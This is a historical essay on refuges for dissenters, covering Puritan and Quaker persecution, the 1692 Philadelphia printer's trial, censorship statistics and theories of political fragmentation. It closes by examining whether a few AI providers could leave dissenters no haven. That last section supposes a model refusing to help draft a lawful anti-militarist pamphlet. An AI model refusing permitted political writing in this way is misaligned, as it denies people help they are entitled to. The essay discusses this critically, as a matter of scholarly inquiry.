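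The survivors kept some Dutch habits. Nockels notes that they still treated marriage as a civil contract made before a magistrate, as Edward Winslow had done in Holland. They had separated from the Church of England, but Nockels also quotes Bradford as later insisting that they accepted all the Reformed churches as true churches.

### The larger migration to Massachusetts Bay

Plymouth had only about 300 people when a much larger Puritan migration began in 1630. Unlike the Separatists, the leaders of the Massachusetts Bay colony considered the Church of England a corrupted but genuine church and hoped to reform it, partly by setting an example. Charles I had given their trading company a charter that set no location for its meetings. The leaders took the charter to New England, which turned the company's officers into a colonial government 3,000 miles from the king.

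Estimates of migration to New England between 1630 and 1642 range from about 13,000 to 21,000 people. Their motives were mixed. Charles I was ruling without Parliament, and William Laud, who became Archbishop of Canterbury in 1633, was removing ministers who would not follow the prescribed ceremonies. But the cloth trade in eastern England was also in trouble, land in America was cheap, and many people went because a relative or their minister was going. Religion and politics seem to have affected at least the timing, since migration nearly stopped in the early 1640s, when Parliament's quarrel with the king gave Puritans hope of reform at home. Some settlers went back.

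From 1631 only church members could vote for the colony's government. In *The Quaker Invasion of Massachusetts*, a nineteenth-century defence of the Quakers, Hallowell thinks this rule helped make the rulers less tolerant than the average colonist. That is plausible but hard to test, because people without a vote left few records of their opinions.

### Roger Williams and Anne Hutchinson

Roger Williams, a minister who arrived in the colony in 1631, argued that the king had no right to grant land that belonged to Native people. He also argued that magistrates should not punish offences against God alone, such as breaking the Sabbath, and he wanted the churches to renounce the Church of England completely. The magistrates could not easily ignore his argument about land, because it challenged the royal charter on which their authority rested.

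The General Court, the colony's legislature and highest court, banished Williams in October 1635. When he kept spreading his views, the magistrates planned to ship him to England. He escaped in January 1636 and founded Providence that year on land the Narragansett leaders Canonicus and Miantonomi let him have. The settlers there agreed to obey the majority "only in civil things".

Anne Hutchinson held meetings in her Boston house to discuss sermons. She accused most of the colony's ministers of teaching that people could earn salvation by good behaviour. At her trial in November 1637 she told the court that God had revealed things to her directly. This convinced the magistrates that she was dangerous, and they banished her. She and her followers settled on Aquidneck, an island south of Providence that the English later called Rhode Island. Providence and the island settlements eventually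 joined to form a single colony.

Rhode Island was a refuge from Massachusetts, itself a Puritan refuge, and its neighbours claimed parts of its territory. In 1643 Williams went to England to secure that territory. He had to sail from Dutch New Amsterdam because Massachusetts had banned him from its ports. Parliament was at war with Charles I, and a parliamentary commission granted the colony a patent in March 1644.

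### *The Bloudy Tenent*

While he was in London, Williams published *The Bloudy Tenent of Persecution*. It appeared in 1644 without his name or the printer's. Most of it is a dialogue between Truth and Peace, and it answers John Cotton, a leading Boston minister who had defended the punishment of religious error. Williams's main arguments were these:

1. In Christ's parable of the wheat and the weeds, the farmer lets both grow until the harvest. Jesus explained that the field is the world, so false worshippers should be left for God to judge.
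2. Ancient Israel was a unique nation under God's direct rule. Its kings punished idolatry, but modern rulers cannot claim the same power from their example.
3. Magistrates get their power from the people. If they could govern the church, then the people, many of them unbelievers, would have power over it too.
4. A church is like a company of merchants in a city. Its members can quarrel, or the company can collapse, without disturbing the city's peace.

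Williams concluded that governments should permit every form of worship, including Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and pagan. This was broader than the toleration Locke proposed more than forty years later. Cotton replied in 1647 that the essential truths of Christianity were clear, so anyone who still rejected them after proper warnings was sinning against his own conscience. A magistrate who punished such a person, he argued, was therefore not punishing conscience. This argument lets the persecutor decide what his victim really believes, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that some people chose to hang for their opinions.

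Rhode Island had no printing press until 1727. In 1644, New England's only press was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched by the government that had banished Williams. He was safe and left alone in his own colony, but he had to publish his book in England, the country the Puritans had fled. The House of Commons ordered it burned in August 1644, although copies survived and reached Cotton.

### Massachusetts and the Quakers

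The Quakers appeared in England around 1650, led by a former shoemaker, George Fox. They believed that an inward light from God could guide every person. They rejected paid clergy and oaths and refused to take off their hats to social superiors. *Quakers in Massachusetts, 1656–1781*, by the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, describes how two Quaker missionaries, Mary Fisher and Ann Austin, landed at Boston in July 1656. The magistrates jailed them, had their books burned and deported them five weeks later.

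The colony had no law against Quakers when this happened. It soon made several, which Hallowell reprints:

- October 1656: a £100 fine for a ship's master who knowingly brought in a Quaker; whipping and forced labour for the Quaker; £5 for each Quaker book imported or hidden.
- October 1657: the loss of an ear for a man who returned after punishment, and of the other ear if he came back again; whipping for a woman; a hot iron through the tongue of either on a third return. Anyone who sheltered a Quaker owed 40 shillings for every hour.
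- May 1658: fines of 10 shillings for attending a Quaker meeting and £5 for speaking at one.
- October 1658: banishment on pain of death.

Twenty-five colonists had petitioned for the death penalty that October. They recalled John of Leiden, whose followers had seized the German city of Münster in the 1530s, and feared that Quakers would try something similar. The Quakers of the 1650s had no army and no plan to take Boston, but the petitioners thought that people who obeyed private revelations might do anything.

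In October 1659 the authorities in Boston hanged two English Quakers, William Robinson and Marmaduke Stephenson. Mary Dyer stood at the gallows with them, a rope around her neck, before the authorities told her they had spared her. She had once lived in Boston and followed Anne Hutchinson to Rhode Island. She came back to Boston in 1660, and the authorities hanged her that June. William Leddra, who had come from Barbados, was the fourth and last Quaker they hanged, in March 1661.

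The General Court published a defence of its law in the month of the first hangings. It compared the colony to a private house, arguing that an owner may keep out strangers and that a stranger he kills for breaking in has only himself to blame. The Court also argued that Christ had told his followers to flee from persecution, so the Quakers who kept coming were either not being persecuted or disobeying Christ.

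The comparison with a house only worked if the court had good title to the land, and the Massachusett could have used the same argument against the English. The comparison also didn't fit colonists who became Quakers in Massachusetts, though the 1658 law applied to them too. Quakers later told the king that six of the eighteen people banished on pain of death were inhabitants of the colony, two of them elderly people who died soon afterwards.

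The argument about flight is stronger, because nearby Rhode Island accepted Quakers. In 1657 the other New England colonies asked it to expel them. Its government answered that it had no law against Quakers, and that they were least interested in places where people let them speak and only argued back. Williams disliked their teaching and debated it with them for several days in 1672, but he did not have them jailed. Dyer could have lived safely in Rhode Island, but she went to Boston because she wanted to confront its magistrates in person.

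### What the king's order changed

Samuel Shattuck of Salem, banished on pain of death, was one of several Quakers who petitioned Charles II in London. They listed 64 imprisonments, three men who had each lost an ear, and five appeals to England that the Boston authorities had refused to allow. Edward Burrough, a leading English Quaker, then told the king that a vein of innocent blood was open in his dominions, and Charles promised to stop it.

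Charles II's order of 9 September 1661, reproduced in Famous Trials' *Royal Mandate for the Release of the Quakers (December, 1661)*, required the New England governments to stop all proceedings against Quakers who faced death or corporal punishment and send them to England for trial. Charles let Shattuck carry it to Boston. On 9 December the General Court ordered the jailer to free the Quakers he held. It sent none of them to England, probably because that would have conceded that English courts could review its decisions.

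The last hanging took place six months before Charles signed the order, which qualifies the state exhibit's claim that the order ended the executions. In May 1661 the General Court had already passed a law under which officers would strip wandering Quakers to the waist and whip them from town to town to the border. Death remained the penalty only for those who kept returning. In June the court released most of its Quaker prisoners under the new law. Hallowell, a partisan writer, attributes the release to fear of the Crown. His explanation is still reasonable, because Charles had regained his throne in 1660 and the colony's charter depended on his goodwill.

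Charles did not want toleration for Quakers everywhere, either. English authorities were jailing them in large numbers, and in June 1662 he wrote to Massachusetts allowing it to make sharp laws against them. The General Court revived the whipping law that October. Elizabeth Hooton, an Englishwoman of about sixty, told the magistrates that the king had given her permission to buy a house in Boston, but they refused to let her. Officers gave her ten lashes in each of three towns, including Cambridge, then left her in the woods. She walked from there to Rhode Island.

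Royal commissioners demanded in 1665 that Quakers be free to go about their ordinary business, and punishments became less frequent. Punishments increased again in 1677, when constables broke up meetings in Boston. The Crown's control over the colony was limited, but its interference protected Quakers more than the colony's distance from London did. That distance had freed the Puritans from Archbishop Laud, but it also left anyone they condemned months away from an authority who could overrule them.

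Rhode Island needed the Crown for the same reason. The charter it obtained from Charles in 1663 promised that nobody there would suffer for a difference of religious opinion that did not disturb the peace. The charter also gave the colony a legal defence against larger neighbours that wanted its land. A law printed in 1719 later narrowed the promise in practice by keeping Catholics and non-Christians from becoming full citizens.

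### Penn's colony

In England, Quakers broke the law by holding their own meetings and refusing to swear oaths of allegiance. A common estimate, based largely on the Quakers' own records, is that about 15,000 went to prison between 1660 and 1685 and about 450 died there. William Penn, an admiral's son who had become a Quaker, was arrested in 1670 for preaching in a London street. Captive Faith's *William Penn (1644–1718) Helps Establish the Right to a Jury Trial* recounts how the magistrates tried to bully the jury into convicting him. The jurors refused, and a higher court ruled that judges could not coerce a jury.

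Penn had an advantage few religious dissenters shared because the king owed his family money. In March 1681, Charles granted him Pennsylvania to settle a debt of about £16,000 to Penn's late father. The charter made Penn the colony's proprietor, with the right to govern it and sell its land, but Charles kept the power to annul its laws and hear final appeals from its courts.

Under Penn's laws of 1682, anyone who believed in one almighty God and lived peaceably could worship as they liked and did not have to pay for anyone else's minister. Officials also had to profess that Jesus Christ was the Son of God and Saviour of the world. This excluded Jews, Muslims and deists from government, although the colony promised them freedom of worship. The laws gave atheists neither freedom of worship nor access to office. Catholics qualified for office at first, but declarations required under English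 law later kept them out.

These terms were generous for the time and attracted Lutherans and Baptists as well as Quakers. But Quakers held most of the power in the early years, and several of the colony's leading magistrates were also ministers in the Quaker meetings.

### The printer and the meeting

William Bradford, a young Quaker who had trained in London, brought a press to the Philadelphia area in 1685. His first publication was an almanac that referred to "Lord Penn". According to *William Bradford, Colonial Printer* (Wall, 1963), the governing council told him to blot out those words and to print nothing more without its licence. In 1687 the Philadelphia Monthly Meeting, the local Quaker church body, ordered him to submit anything that concerned Quakers. It also had him recall another almanac, which it thought frivolous, and paid him £4 for the destroyed copies.

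In 1689 Bradford printed the colony's own charter, against the council's wishes and without his name. When the governor questioned him, he refused to confess and argued that a printer had to take work from both sides of a dispute to make a living. He was planning to return to England when the Quakers persuaded him to stay with a salary of £40 a year and, later, a promise to buy at least 200 copies of every book they approved. They were now both his best customers and his censors. A Dutch printer who offended one town could move to another or find different clients, but Bradford had the only press in the colony.

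The trouble became serious when the Quakers quarrelled over George Keith, a Scottish Quaker and schoolmaster. Johns (1994), in *Convincement and Disillusionment*, describes him as one of the movement's most able theologians. Keith thought that Quakers were neglecting the historical Jesus. He taught that salvation required faith in Christ's death and resurrection as well as in the inward light, and he wanted members to accept a statement of belief. His opponents replied that the inward light was enough. Bradford offered to print for both sides, but the Monthly Meeting would not let him. He sided with Keith and ended his contract with the Quakers in April 1692.

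In June, 28 Quaker ministers condemned Keith without a hearing. He appealed to the yearly meeting in a printed sheet containing twelve points for discussion. The last four concerned a sloop stolen by pirates, which Quaker magistrates had sent men to recover by force. Keith asked whether a Quaker could hire men to fight and still be a Quaker, given the movement's rejection of all weapons.

On 24 August five magistrates jailed Bradford for publishing a seditious paper. They also jailed John McComb, a tailor and innkeeper who had passed on two copies. Officers seized the remaining sheets and much of Bradford's type.

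### The trials of December 1692

The fullest account, *New-England's spirit of persecution transmitted to Pennsilvania* (1693), comes from the defendants' side. Keith and Budd seem to have written it together, using Bradford's report of his trial. A London bookseller reprinted it that year under the title *The Trials of Peter Bess, George Keith, Thomas Budd, and William Bradford*. It is hostile to the court throughout, but it includes the magistrates' warrant and public statement.

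In that statement, issued the day after the arrests, the magistrates said that they were prosecuting only the passages that tended to sedition, "not any part relating to Differences in Religion". Keith had called the deputy governor, Thomas Lloyd, impudent, and his sheet might discourage people from resisting pirates, which a government in a small port had some reason to worry about. But two justices, a Lutheran and a Baptist, refused to take part because they regarded the whole affair as a religious quarrel among Quakers.

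The two justices had the stronger argument. The points about the sloop were an appeal to a Quaker meeting to decide what Quakers believed. They looked like an attack on the government because the same men ran the meeting and the government. Thomas Lloyd and Samuel Jennings, one of the magistrates, had signed the condemnation of Keith as ministers. When defendants said they had criticised Jennings as a minister, the prosecutor, David Lloyd, replied that nobody could separate the man from the magistrate. The Separatists in Leiden did not run the city, so a member who insulted his elder was not attacking the government.

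The court fined Peter Boss £6 for a letter accusing Jennings of drunkenness and gambling on a horse race. It fined Keith and Thomas Budd, a fellow dissident, £5 each for a pamphlet that called Jennings "too high and imperious". Jennings sat on the bench when the court gave judgment, though he was the offended party and also collected the governor's fines. Keith and Budd compared their case to Penn's 1670 trial, in which the jury first found him guilty only of speaking in the street. They asked to appeal to the Crown, as Penn's charter allowed, but the court refused, just as Boston had refused its Quakers' requests to appeal.

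Bradford was charged with printing a seditious paper and leaving his name off it. The second charge relied on England's Licensing Act of 1662. Jennings had cited this law in October. Bradford replied that he knew when it had expired, and another justice told him that it had been revived. The Act had lapsed and been renewed in England, so both were right, but it was doubtful whether it applied in Pennsylvania. Keith pointed out that most of Penn's books had appeared in England without a printer's name while the Act was in force.

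Bradford defended himself and told the jurors that they should decide whether the paper was seditious. The prosecutor wanted them to decide only whether Bradford had printed it. Wall notes that the same issue arose in 1735 at the New York trial of John Peter Zenger, Bradford's former apprentice, whose lawyer won an acquittal.

The jury stayed out for about 48 hours and could not agree. Wall repeats a well-known story that the main evidence, the type from Bradford's shop, fell to pieces on the floor when a juror handled it. The account of 1693 follows the jury closely but does not mention this. According to that account, three jurors who were not Quakers wanted better proof that Bradford had printed the sheet, while the nine others would not acquit him. The court discharged the jury, kept his type and told him to answer again at the next session.

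### A royal governor steps in

By this time William III had taken the government of Pennsylvania from Penn, whose friendship with James II had made him suspect, and given it to Benjamin Fletcher, the governor of New York. Fletcher arrived in April 1693 and reviewed the case. Bradford later wrote that Fletcher told him he had been imprisoned over a religious difference, released him and ordered the sheriff to return his tools from Jennings's house.

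Jennings and McComb said that the prisoners had gone home before Fletcher came. Wall sides with them, because Bradford's press in Philadelphia produced at least four works in 1693 before he left. Fletcher's intervention may therefore have done more to recover Bradford's type than to free him. Fletcher was not a neutral judge, since New York's council had advertised for a printer in March and Bradford's employment there ran from 10 April. He also had little support among the Quakers. According to minutes summarised by British History Online, he told the New York council that he could "prevail little" with Pennsylvania's people, though they had submitted to royal government.

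Philadelphia was much milder than Boston. Nobody was whipped or hanged, the fines were modest, and Keith was free to sail for England, where he later became an Anglican priest. But only eleven years after Penn obtained a charter for his refuge, its Quaker rulers had jailed the printer Bradford and taken his livelihood over a dispute about Quaker belief. He had to leave to print against them freely, and he published the defendants' account in New York. The London reprint carried an official licence dated 19 October 1693, issued under the same Act that the Quaker magistrates had tried to use against him.

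## Did havens save dissenting ideas?

Many histories of dissent contain an episode like William Bradford's move to New York, and they suggest that without havens the ideas would have died. That claim has four premises:

1. The authorities at home would have suppressed the work.
2. A haven let it appear.
3. The work got back to readers at home.
4. It helped to change what the majority there accepted.

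The earlier cases leave little doubt about the second premise, but a work can satisfy the first three and still fail the last. David Calderwood's *Perth Assembly* reached its Scottish readers, but in 1621 the Scottish Parliament ratified the ceremonies the book attacked. The church did not reject them until 1638, during a revolt against Charles I.

### Many states, one market

In 1742 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, that nothing favoured learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". He credited competition between neighbours, but put more weight on the limits that small territories placed on power and authority. An opinion popular in one country would meet critics in the next. The French, for example, embraced Descartes's physics until foreigners found its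 weak points. Hume contrasted Europe with China, a single empire where he thought nobody dared to resist the authority of Confucius. But he knew little about China, where scholars had argued over the Confucian texts for centuries.

The economic historian E. L. Jones developed the idea in *The European Miracle* (1981). He argued that Europe gained from being a "states system", a set of governments that competed with and copied one another. Its wars were expensive, but no single ruler could ruin the whole continent with a bad decision, and skilled people could take their trades to a rival who wanted them.

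Another economic historian, Joel Mokyr, applied this reasoning to persecution in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth* (2007). He describes thinkers as sellers who try to persuade an audience and earn a reputation, and often a post, in return. Established authorities can use force to keep new sellers out, but in Europe they failed because they could not act together. Catholic and Protestant rulers opposed each other, the Habsburgs fought the Bourbons, and Pope Paul IV even denounced Cardinal Reginald Pole, who led the Catholic restoration in England, as a heretic. A fugitive could usually find a protector, who might agree with him or might just enjoy annoying a rival.

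But Mokyr does not think fragmentation is enough. A book takes as much work to write for a hundred readers as for ten thousand, so if every small state were also a closed market, few people would find it worthwhile to develop a new idea. He draws this as two curves, which amount to:

ideas = min{S(f), A(f)}

Here f is the degree of political fragmentation. S(f) is the number of ideas that writers can safely put forward, which rises with f because persecution gets harder. A(f) is the number that the available audience will reward, which falls with f because the audience shrinks. The lower of the two sets the limit. A great empire has many readers but can silence writers, while isolated small states are less able to silence writers but offer them few readers. Mokyr argues that Europe combined political fragmentation with a large audience because Latin, translations, letters and the Republic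 of Letters gave a writer in Rotterdam readers in Paris and London.

Mokyr's diagram contains no data, and its "China" and "Africa" are only labels for the two extremes. One of his footnotes has a better illustration of the argument. Chu Shun-shui, a Chinese scholar loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty, fled to Vietnam, where he was imprisoned, and then to Japan. He found safety there, eventually became adviser to a Japanese lord and attracted a following, but his work remained unknown in China until refugees came across it in Japan after 1898.

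The case of Miguel Servetus, a Spanish physician who denied the Trinity, fits the other half of the theory. In 1553 an associate of Calvin's in Geneva helped the Catholic inquisitors at Vienne, in France, to identify him. Servetus escaped from their prison, but someone recognised him as he passed through Geneva, and the Protestant authorities there burned him. The two sides disagreed about most things, but both condemned Servetus, so crossing the border between them did not protect him.

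Mokyr wanted to explain economic growth, so many of his examples are astronomers, physicians and chemists. He acknowledges that philosophers and theologians seemed more threatening to the authorities. His theory is therefore probably too optimistic about writers like the Socinians, whom Calvinists and Catholics both wanted to silence.

### What censorship did to Italian scholars

The best quantitative evidence for the first premise comes from Italy. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected the names of scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in WorldCat, a catalogue covering thousands of libraries, and checked the names against the Roman Index. This gave them 2,944 published scholars, whom they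 compared with scholars elsewhere.

| Period | Italy: median publications per scholar | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe | Italian scholars censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 27 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 53 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 61 | 8% |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 59 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 51 | 5% |

The Index dates from 1559, so the censored scholars in the first two rows were mostly dead when the Church banned their work. At first the Church censored the most widely published authors. The gap between censored and other authors later narrowed, which Blasutto and de la Croix take as a sign that talented people had moved to safer subjects. One of their examples is Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up the subject for canon law.

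A fall in publications after 1559 does not prove that censorship caused it, since Italy's economy was declining too. Blasutto and de la Croix therefore built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the one before. Books are either compliant or "revolutionary", and printers specialise in whichever kind offers them the better manuscripts. The Church removes a fraction β of the revolutionary books, which leaves the next generation fewer to learn from. If m is the revolutionary share of printing in one generation, their equation for the next can be written as:

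next m = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

Without censorship, a revolutionary share above 50 per cent keeps growing and a share below it keeps shrinking. Censorship raises that tipping point to 1/(2 − β), where β measures the strength of censorship. With β estimated at 18 per cent, the tipping point is about 55 per cent. The revolutionary share in 1470–1539 was an estimated 52 per cent, so it would have grown without Church censorship but shrank with it. In the simulations, it fell to 29 per cent by 1680–1749 instead of rising to 62 per cent.

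They conclude that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per Italian scholar would have been 43 per cent higher in that last period. Their alternative versions of the model gave between 27 and 59 per cent. A constant income per head would have raised it by only 12 per cent. The 43 per cent applies to the average logarithm, which rises from 4.2 to 6.0, so a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications. That is enough to close the whole gap with Britain, which seems a lot to attribute to one cause.

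The result is also uncertain because Blasutto and de la Croix could not observe the revolutionary share directly. They inferred it from the much smaller share of authors on the Index, and their result depends on the revolutionary share starting just above one half. Modern library catalogues also omit books that censors managed to destroy, and the number of editions is a rough guide to quality. But the direction of the result is plausible, and they found that about half of the loss came from talent moving into compliant work. A foreign press could not save books that were never written. At most, knowing that such a press existed might have encouraged someone to try writing them.

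Italy is also a problem for the simplest version of the fragmentation theory, because it contained many states, yet its scholars fell behind those of Britain and France. Blasutto and de la Croix think that rivalry between the states did restrain the Church, since any of them could shelter heretics if it became too repressive. But the Church's Index and Inquisition operated across state borders. Mokyr's version fits Italy better, because it relies on disagreement between authorities rather than on the number of states. The Church forbade Galileo to publish after his trial in 1633, so his last major book, *Two New Sciences*, came out in Leiden in 1638, while he was under house arrest near Florence.

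### Manuscripts and secret presses

A writer whose work could not be printed legally at home did not always need a foreign haven. Jean Meslier, a village priest in the Ardennes, left three handwritten copies of a long attack on religion and the rich when he died in 1729. The work circulated secretly in manuscript for decades. In 1762 Voltaire published a shortened version that presented the atheist Meslier as a believer in God. Writers could also use secret presses. In 1588 and 1589 the English satirist who called himself Martin Marprelate attacked the bishops in tracts printed on a press that his helpers moved from house to house.

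These alternatives weaken the first premise because they show that home authorities could not suppress everything, but they were poor substitutes for a printing shop in Amsterdam. Officers caught Marprelate's printers near Manchester within a year. Copying a book as long as Meslier's by hand took weeks, so few people could have owned a copy, and the complete text was not printed until 1864, in Amsterdam.

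Some dissenters wrote at home and were printed abroad. Tommaso Campanella, an Italian friar, spent 27 years in a Naples jail after being sentenced in 1599. Mokyr notes that conditions were mild enough for him to write seven books and a defence of Galileo there, partly because the Emperor and the Duke of Bavaria were using their influence on his behalf. He still needed a press elsewhere, and his German admirer Tobias Adami took some of the manuscripts away and had them printed in Frankfurt.

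### The records of a smuggling trade

For the third premise, historians have relied heavily on one Swiss firm whose papers survived, the Société typographique de Neuchâtel. It operated from 1769 to 1794, later than most of the havens discussed here, but did the same kind of work. Neuchâtel, a principality of the King of Prussia, lay just across the Jura mountains from France. History of Information's *The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe Project* credits the firm with about 220 publications, most of them pirated. It also sold other publishers' books.

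The American historian Robert Darnton spent some thirty years studying these papers and found that smuggling was an organised business. Middlemen called insurers hired porters to carry crates of books along mountain paths. They charged a percentage of the crates' value and paid the owner if customs officers seized them. In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), Darnton used booksellers' orders to work out which illegal books sold best. Near the top were Louis-Sébastien Mercier's novel about Paris in the year 2440, a scandalous life of Louis XV's mistress Madame du Barry, and the Baron d'Holbach's atheist *System of Nature*. The book trade called all of these "philosophical books", a term it also used for pornography.

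Darnton's ranking depended on the firm being typical. *The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe Project and the STN Database* reports that historians had long considered the firm's archive representative of the wider trade because the firm sold other publishers' editions alongside its own. In theory, a bookseller in Lyon or Bordeaux could order whatever his customers wanted from the firm.

Simon Burrows and Mark Curran tested this by entering the firm's whole recorded trade in a database, which went online in 2012 and tracks about 400,000 copies of 4,000 books. Darnton called the database "wonderful" in his *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe*, but Curran used it to challenge Darnton's reading of the archive in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*. In *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel*, Burrows and Curran asked whether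 the firm was a typical European publisher or a provincial one that dealt mainly with Switzerland.

Burrows (2017), in *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, later admitted that he had begun the project without sufficiently questioning how representative the archive was.

Their doubts are reasonable. Booksellers ordered what they thought this firm could supply, and a shop that could get a book from somewhere closer or cheaper had no reason to order it from Neuchâtel. Readers could buy prayer books and almanacs from French printers. The archive is therefore weak evidence of what the French read most, or even of which forbidden books they preferred. But the third premise depends only on forbidden books crossing the border regularly and in quantity, and the archive is still strong evidence of that.

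In June 1783 the French foreign minister, the Comte de Vergennes, ordered that all imported books go to Paris for inspection, wherever in France their buyers lived. The detour made even legal shipments slow and expensive and badly damaged the firm's French trade.

### The works nobody knows about

The Neuchâtel firm's papers survived by accident, and BSECS's *French Book Trade database* describes the firm as otherwise unexceptional. Selective survival of evidence is a problem for the whole history of havens. To measure how much havens helped, a historian would need to compare the proportions of dissenting works that survived with and without a haven's help. Both proportions depend on how many works were lost, but libraries mostly hold the ones that survived.

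Judging havens by the books that survive can understate or overstate their importance. If censors destroyed many manuscripts whose authors never found a foreign printer, havens mattered more than the surviving books suggest. But offshore editions that sank, rotted or were seized by customs officers have disappeared too, which makes the havens look more reliable than they were. Survival can also depend on very few copies. The authorities burned Servetus's last book with him. Three copies are known today, but for a long time hardly anyone could read it.

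### Whether the books changed anything

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Darnton thought forbidden books weakened respect for the French monarchy before the Revolution. The French historian Roger Chartier objected that nobles who later fled the Revolution had owned many of the same books. He also suggested that people who had already lost respect for the king may have been readier to buy libels about him. Sales figures cannot settle this because they don't show whether the books changed what readers believed.

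Political events often did more than books to change what a government allowed. Locke's *Letter* could appear legally in London because William III had invaded. The havens still mattered, since William's expedition sailed from the Dutch Republic with English and Scottish exiles on board. Havens protected people and preserved their arguments until conditions at home changed, but could not control when that happened. French Protestants had no civil status from Louis XIV's reign until an edict of 1787.

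Fragmentation also protected persecutors. The same independence that let a tolerant prince shelter heretics made it hard for outside powers to stop a cruel one from jailing them. Protestant rulers took in Huguenots after 1685 but could not make Louis XIV restore their churches, and distance from London gave the magistrates of Massachusetts similar freedom to persecute. A single European empire might have protected or persecuted dissenters everywhere. The division into many states made both outcomes unlikely, which helped writers who could move much more than families who could not.

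### Exit and voice

People who leave may weaken the opposition they leave behind. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm, organisation or state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. The threat of leaving can make a protest more effective. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and they are often the ones who would have protested most. Loyalty keeps some of them from leaving long enough to try protest.

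East Germany seemed to confirm that emigration weakens dissent at home. More than two and a half million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and afterwards it expelled some of its critics or let West Germany buy them out of prison. The opposition remained weaker than in Poland, whose dissidents had no second Polish state to go to.

The pattern broke in 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and thousands of East Germans escaped that way or crowded into West German embassies. Their departure set off demonstrations instead of quietening the country. Some protesters in Leipzig had been shouting that they wanted to get out, but others began to answer "We're staying here", and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched. A month later the government opened the Wall. In a 1993 article, Hirschman accepted that his earlier view that more exit meant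 less voice had been too simple. Leaving is usually a private act, but so many people left at once that it became a public event. It shocked loyal citizens into speaking out and showed them that the government was losing control.

The Huguenot emigration looks more like emigration from East Germany before 1989. Louis XIV got rid of likely organisers of resistance by letting the pastors go, much as the East German government did by expelling its critics. Voice did not disappear, however. Laypeople who claimed to be prophets helped inspire the 1702 revolt of the Camisards, Protestant peasants in the Cévennes mountains. From 1715 a young preacher, Antoine Court, began to rebuild secret congregations in the south of France. He later moved to Lausanne, where a seminary trained pastors and sent them back to France at the risk of their lives.

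Thousands of Puritans emigrated from England to Massachusetts in the 1630s, but enough remained to help bring down Charles I's government in the following decade. The effect of exit therefore seems to depend partly on how many leaders leave and whether they stay in touch. Printing abroad made it easier for writers to leave and still be heard at home, because they could send books back. Jurieu's letters from Rotterdam brought Protestants in France opinions they could not safely have published themselves, though the letters could not replace a pastor who had fled.

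### A right to leave

Some philosophers give leaving a much larger role. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who edited Bayle's *Philosophical Commentary* with John Kilcullen, makes the freedom to leave the basis of toleration in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argues from freedom of conscience that, because people disagree deeply about how to live, nobody should have to live in a way their conscience forbids. People should therefore be free to form communities under their own rules, even strict or illiberal ones, and the state should not impose its idea of justice on them. But freedom of conscience also means that no community may keep a member who wants to go. Kukathas pictures society as an archipelago of such communities in a sea of mutual toleration.

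Under Kukathas's theory, a Quaker meeting could discipline George Keith for his theology as long as he was free to leave, but the Philadelphia magistrates went too far when they fined him and jailed his printer. The theory also lets no authority decide which beliefs are reasonable enough to tolerate, a power that seventeenth-century rulers regularly abused.

Critics reply that a right to leave does little for people who can't use it. In a 2002 essay, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that women in strict religious communities often have the most reason to leave and the least chance of doing so. They may have had less schooling, married young and learned to regard any other life as unthinkable. A person who leaves can also lose her children and everyone she knows. Kukathas accepts that the losses can be great but denies that they make someone unfree to go. That may be true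 as a definition of freedom, but it is a weaker answer if the right to leave is supposed to be the main protection against abuse, because a community has less reason to treat members well when it knows they would lose too much by leaving.

The Holy Roman Empire had tried something like Kukathas's rule. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let its princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and move. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 gave many of them at least three years to do so. In October 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg made leaving compulsory for his Protestant subjects, giving those without land eight days and landowners up to three months. About 20,000 people left, many of them in winter.

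Most of the Salzburgers survived as a group because the King of Prussia wanted settlers and invited them in. Kukathas also recognises that freedom to leave needs a wider society willing to receive those who go. The poor Huguenots whom Leiden turned away in 1682 had managed to leave France but still had to find another town.

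## The argument that a few AI providers would leave no outside

The Protestants whom the archbishop drove out of Salzburg could go to Prussia, and a writer whom the French censors turned down could try a printer in Amsterdam. Each relied on an authority that disagreed with the one at home. If people came to do most of their reading and writing with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and a handful of companies supplied it, a future dissenter might find no such authority anywhere. Set out in steps, the argument is:

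1. People come to depend on AI to write, publish, find and judge texts.
2. A few providers, the companies that run AI models and set the rules for using them, supply nearly all of it.
3. Those providers follow the views of the same majority.
4. Nothing usable lies beyond them.
5. A dissenter therefore has no haven.

The fourth premise concerns foreign providers and models that people can download and run themselves. But the argument can also fail at an earlier premise.

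### Writing with AI and being found through it

The argument concerns large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and produce new text on request. People use them to draft letters and articles, and chatbots built on them summarise web content. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), social media companies increasingly use them to help moderate posts. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews what Meta allows on Facebook and Instagram.

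AI therefore already has some part in all four activities, but a dissenter could lose much more in some than in others. Suppose a retired engineer wants to publish a pamphlet arguing that her country should abolish its army. If a model refuses to help her write it, she can write it herself, as everyone did until recently. She loses some time and perhaps some polish, but she is not imprisoned, and nobody seals her type as officers in Leiden sealed William Brewster's. Of the four conditions of a haven, the refusal slightly affects the means to publish and leaves the other three unchanged.

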